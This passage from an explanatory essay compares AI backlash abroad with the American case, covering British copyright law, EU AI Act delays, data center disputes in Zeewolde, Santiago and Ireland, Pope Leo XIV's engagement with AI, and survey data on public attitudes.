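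Britain adopted neither the exception the companies wanted nor the disclosure the artists wanted. This stalemate suits the companies better, because they can train a model abroad and sell it in Britain. Getty Images had to drop its main claim against the image company Stability AI because it lacked evidence that the training took place there. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the finished model was not itself an illegal copy of Getty's pictures.

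### Europe delays its own rules

The European Union passed its AI Act before any backlash on the American scale, so companies there lobbied to loosen an existing law. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code on complying with the Act's rules for general-purpose models, but Meta refused.

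Businesses set the terms of the debate over the EU's AI Act by presenting the law as a threat to Europe's competitiveness, much as American companies had invoked competition with China. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as software for hiring or credit decisions, by up to 16 months. More than 120 civil society groups called the wider package of changes the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the main deadline from August 2026 to December 2027. They also added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

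So the companies got most of the delay they had asked for, while their American counterparts were losing ground. But the delay did not cover the separate duties of companies that build general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The opposition came mainly from professional campaigners and members of the European Parliament. Voters may have been less involved partly because many had no firm view of AI. In Mandate's survey, 41% to 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about its merits or didn't know what they thought.

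### Data centers before ChatGPT

Disputes over data centers abroad began before most people had used a chatbot. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, the council approved a huge Meta data center in December 2021. Residents objected to the loss of farmland and the demand for electricity, and a local party that opposed the project won the council election in March 2022. Meta abandoned the plan that July, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The national government had paused permits for the largest data centers, and it later restricted such centers to a few places.

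In Santiago, Chile, residents fought a Google data center over its use of groundwater during a long drought. Google had received an environmental permit in 2020. In 2024 a court told the authorities to reconsider the permit in light of climate change, and Google said it would start again with a design that used air cooling.

In Ireland, engineers and regulators did more than protesters to slow data center construction. Data centers used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator had largely stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator allowed connections to resume, as developers wanted, but required new data centers to provide generation or storage to match their demand.

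These cases support the view that local burdens start such fights, since fear of AI could hardly have caused them. They also suggest that the fights are more intense in the United States, where there has been far more construction. Mandate found that 63% of Americans thought a data center next door would be bad news. In European countries, the share was between a third and a half of that. The best-known counts of cancelled projects, such as Heatmap's, cover only the United States, so they don't measure opposition elsewhere.

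### The Pope and the AI companies

The Vatican began by working with technology companies. Microsoft and IBM signed its *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, a set of non-binding principles, in 2020. Pope Leo XIV took a more political approach. Days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had defended workers during the Industrial Revolution, and that AI posed similar challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. A year later, he made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a formal letter to the whole Church.

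Pope Leo calls for rules rather than a ban, as Social Europe notes, so companies can engage with him without giving up much. Chris Olah of Anthropic spoke at the Vatican the same month, which gave his company a respected audience for its warnings and the Church an insider's testimony about the industry. The Pope can focus discussion on human dignity and work, but he can't fine a company or refuse it a permit.

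There is little evidence that Pope Leo has changed public opinion on AI. Italy and Brazil, which have large Catholic populations, were among the most worried countries in Pew's 2025 survey, but Pew finished interviewing there before his election. Mexico and Poland, also largely Catholic, were close to the median.

### Where people can act on their worries

Several causes of the American backlash also appear abroad. Many people elsewhere fear for jobs. Many also distrust business leaders. In Edelman's poll, only 33% of Germans and 32% of Britons trusted chief executives to tell the truth about generative AI, hardly more than the 27% of Americans who did. Worry about children has also led to action abroad. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023, partly because of risks to minors, more than a year before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida.

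People who worry little about AI in general can still turn against a particular use of it. South Korea, the least worried country in Pew's 2025 survey, introduced AI textbooks in schools in March of that year. Teachers and parents complained about errors, workload and screen time. In August the National Assembly removed the books' official status, despite objections from publishers who had invested heavily in them.

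These countries have no close equivalent to the lawsuits by elected attorneys general, the binding local votes or the super PACs. In Britain, ministers can overrule a council that refuses a data center, residents can rarely force a binding vote on one, and legal limits on campaign spending rule out anything like Leading the Future. The argument about China is also less persuasive in countries that are not competing for the lead. In Pew's 2026 survey, people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka trusted China more than the United States to regulate AI, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026).

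Widespread dislike of AI does not seem to be enough to produce a backlash like the American one. Britons are almost as negative about AI as Americans, but they have had fewer data centers to fight, and their political institutions give them fewer ways to take on the companies directly. The British case alone can't show which of these differences matters more. If Britain builds the large data centers its government wants and opposition stays weak, the difference in institutions will look like the better explanation.
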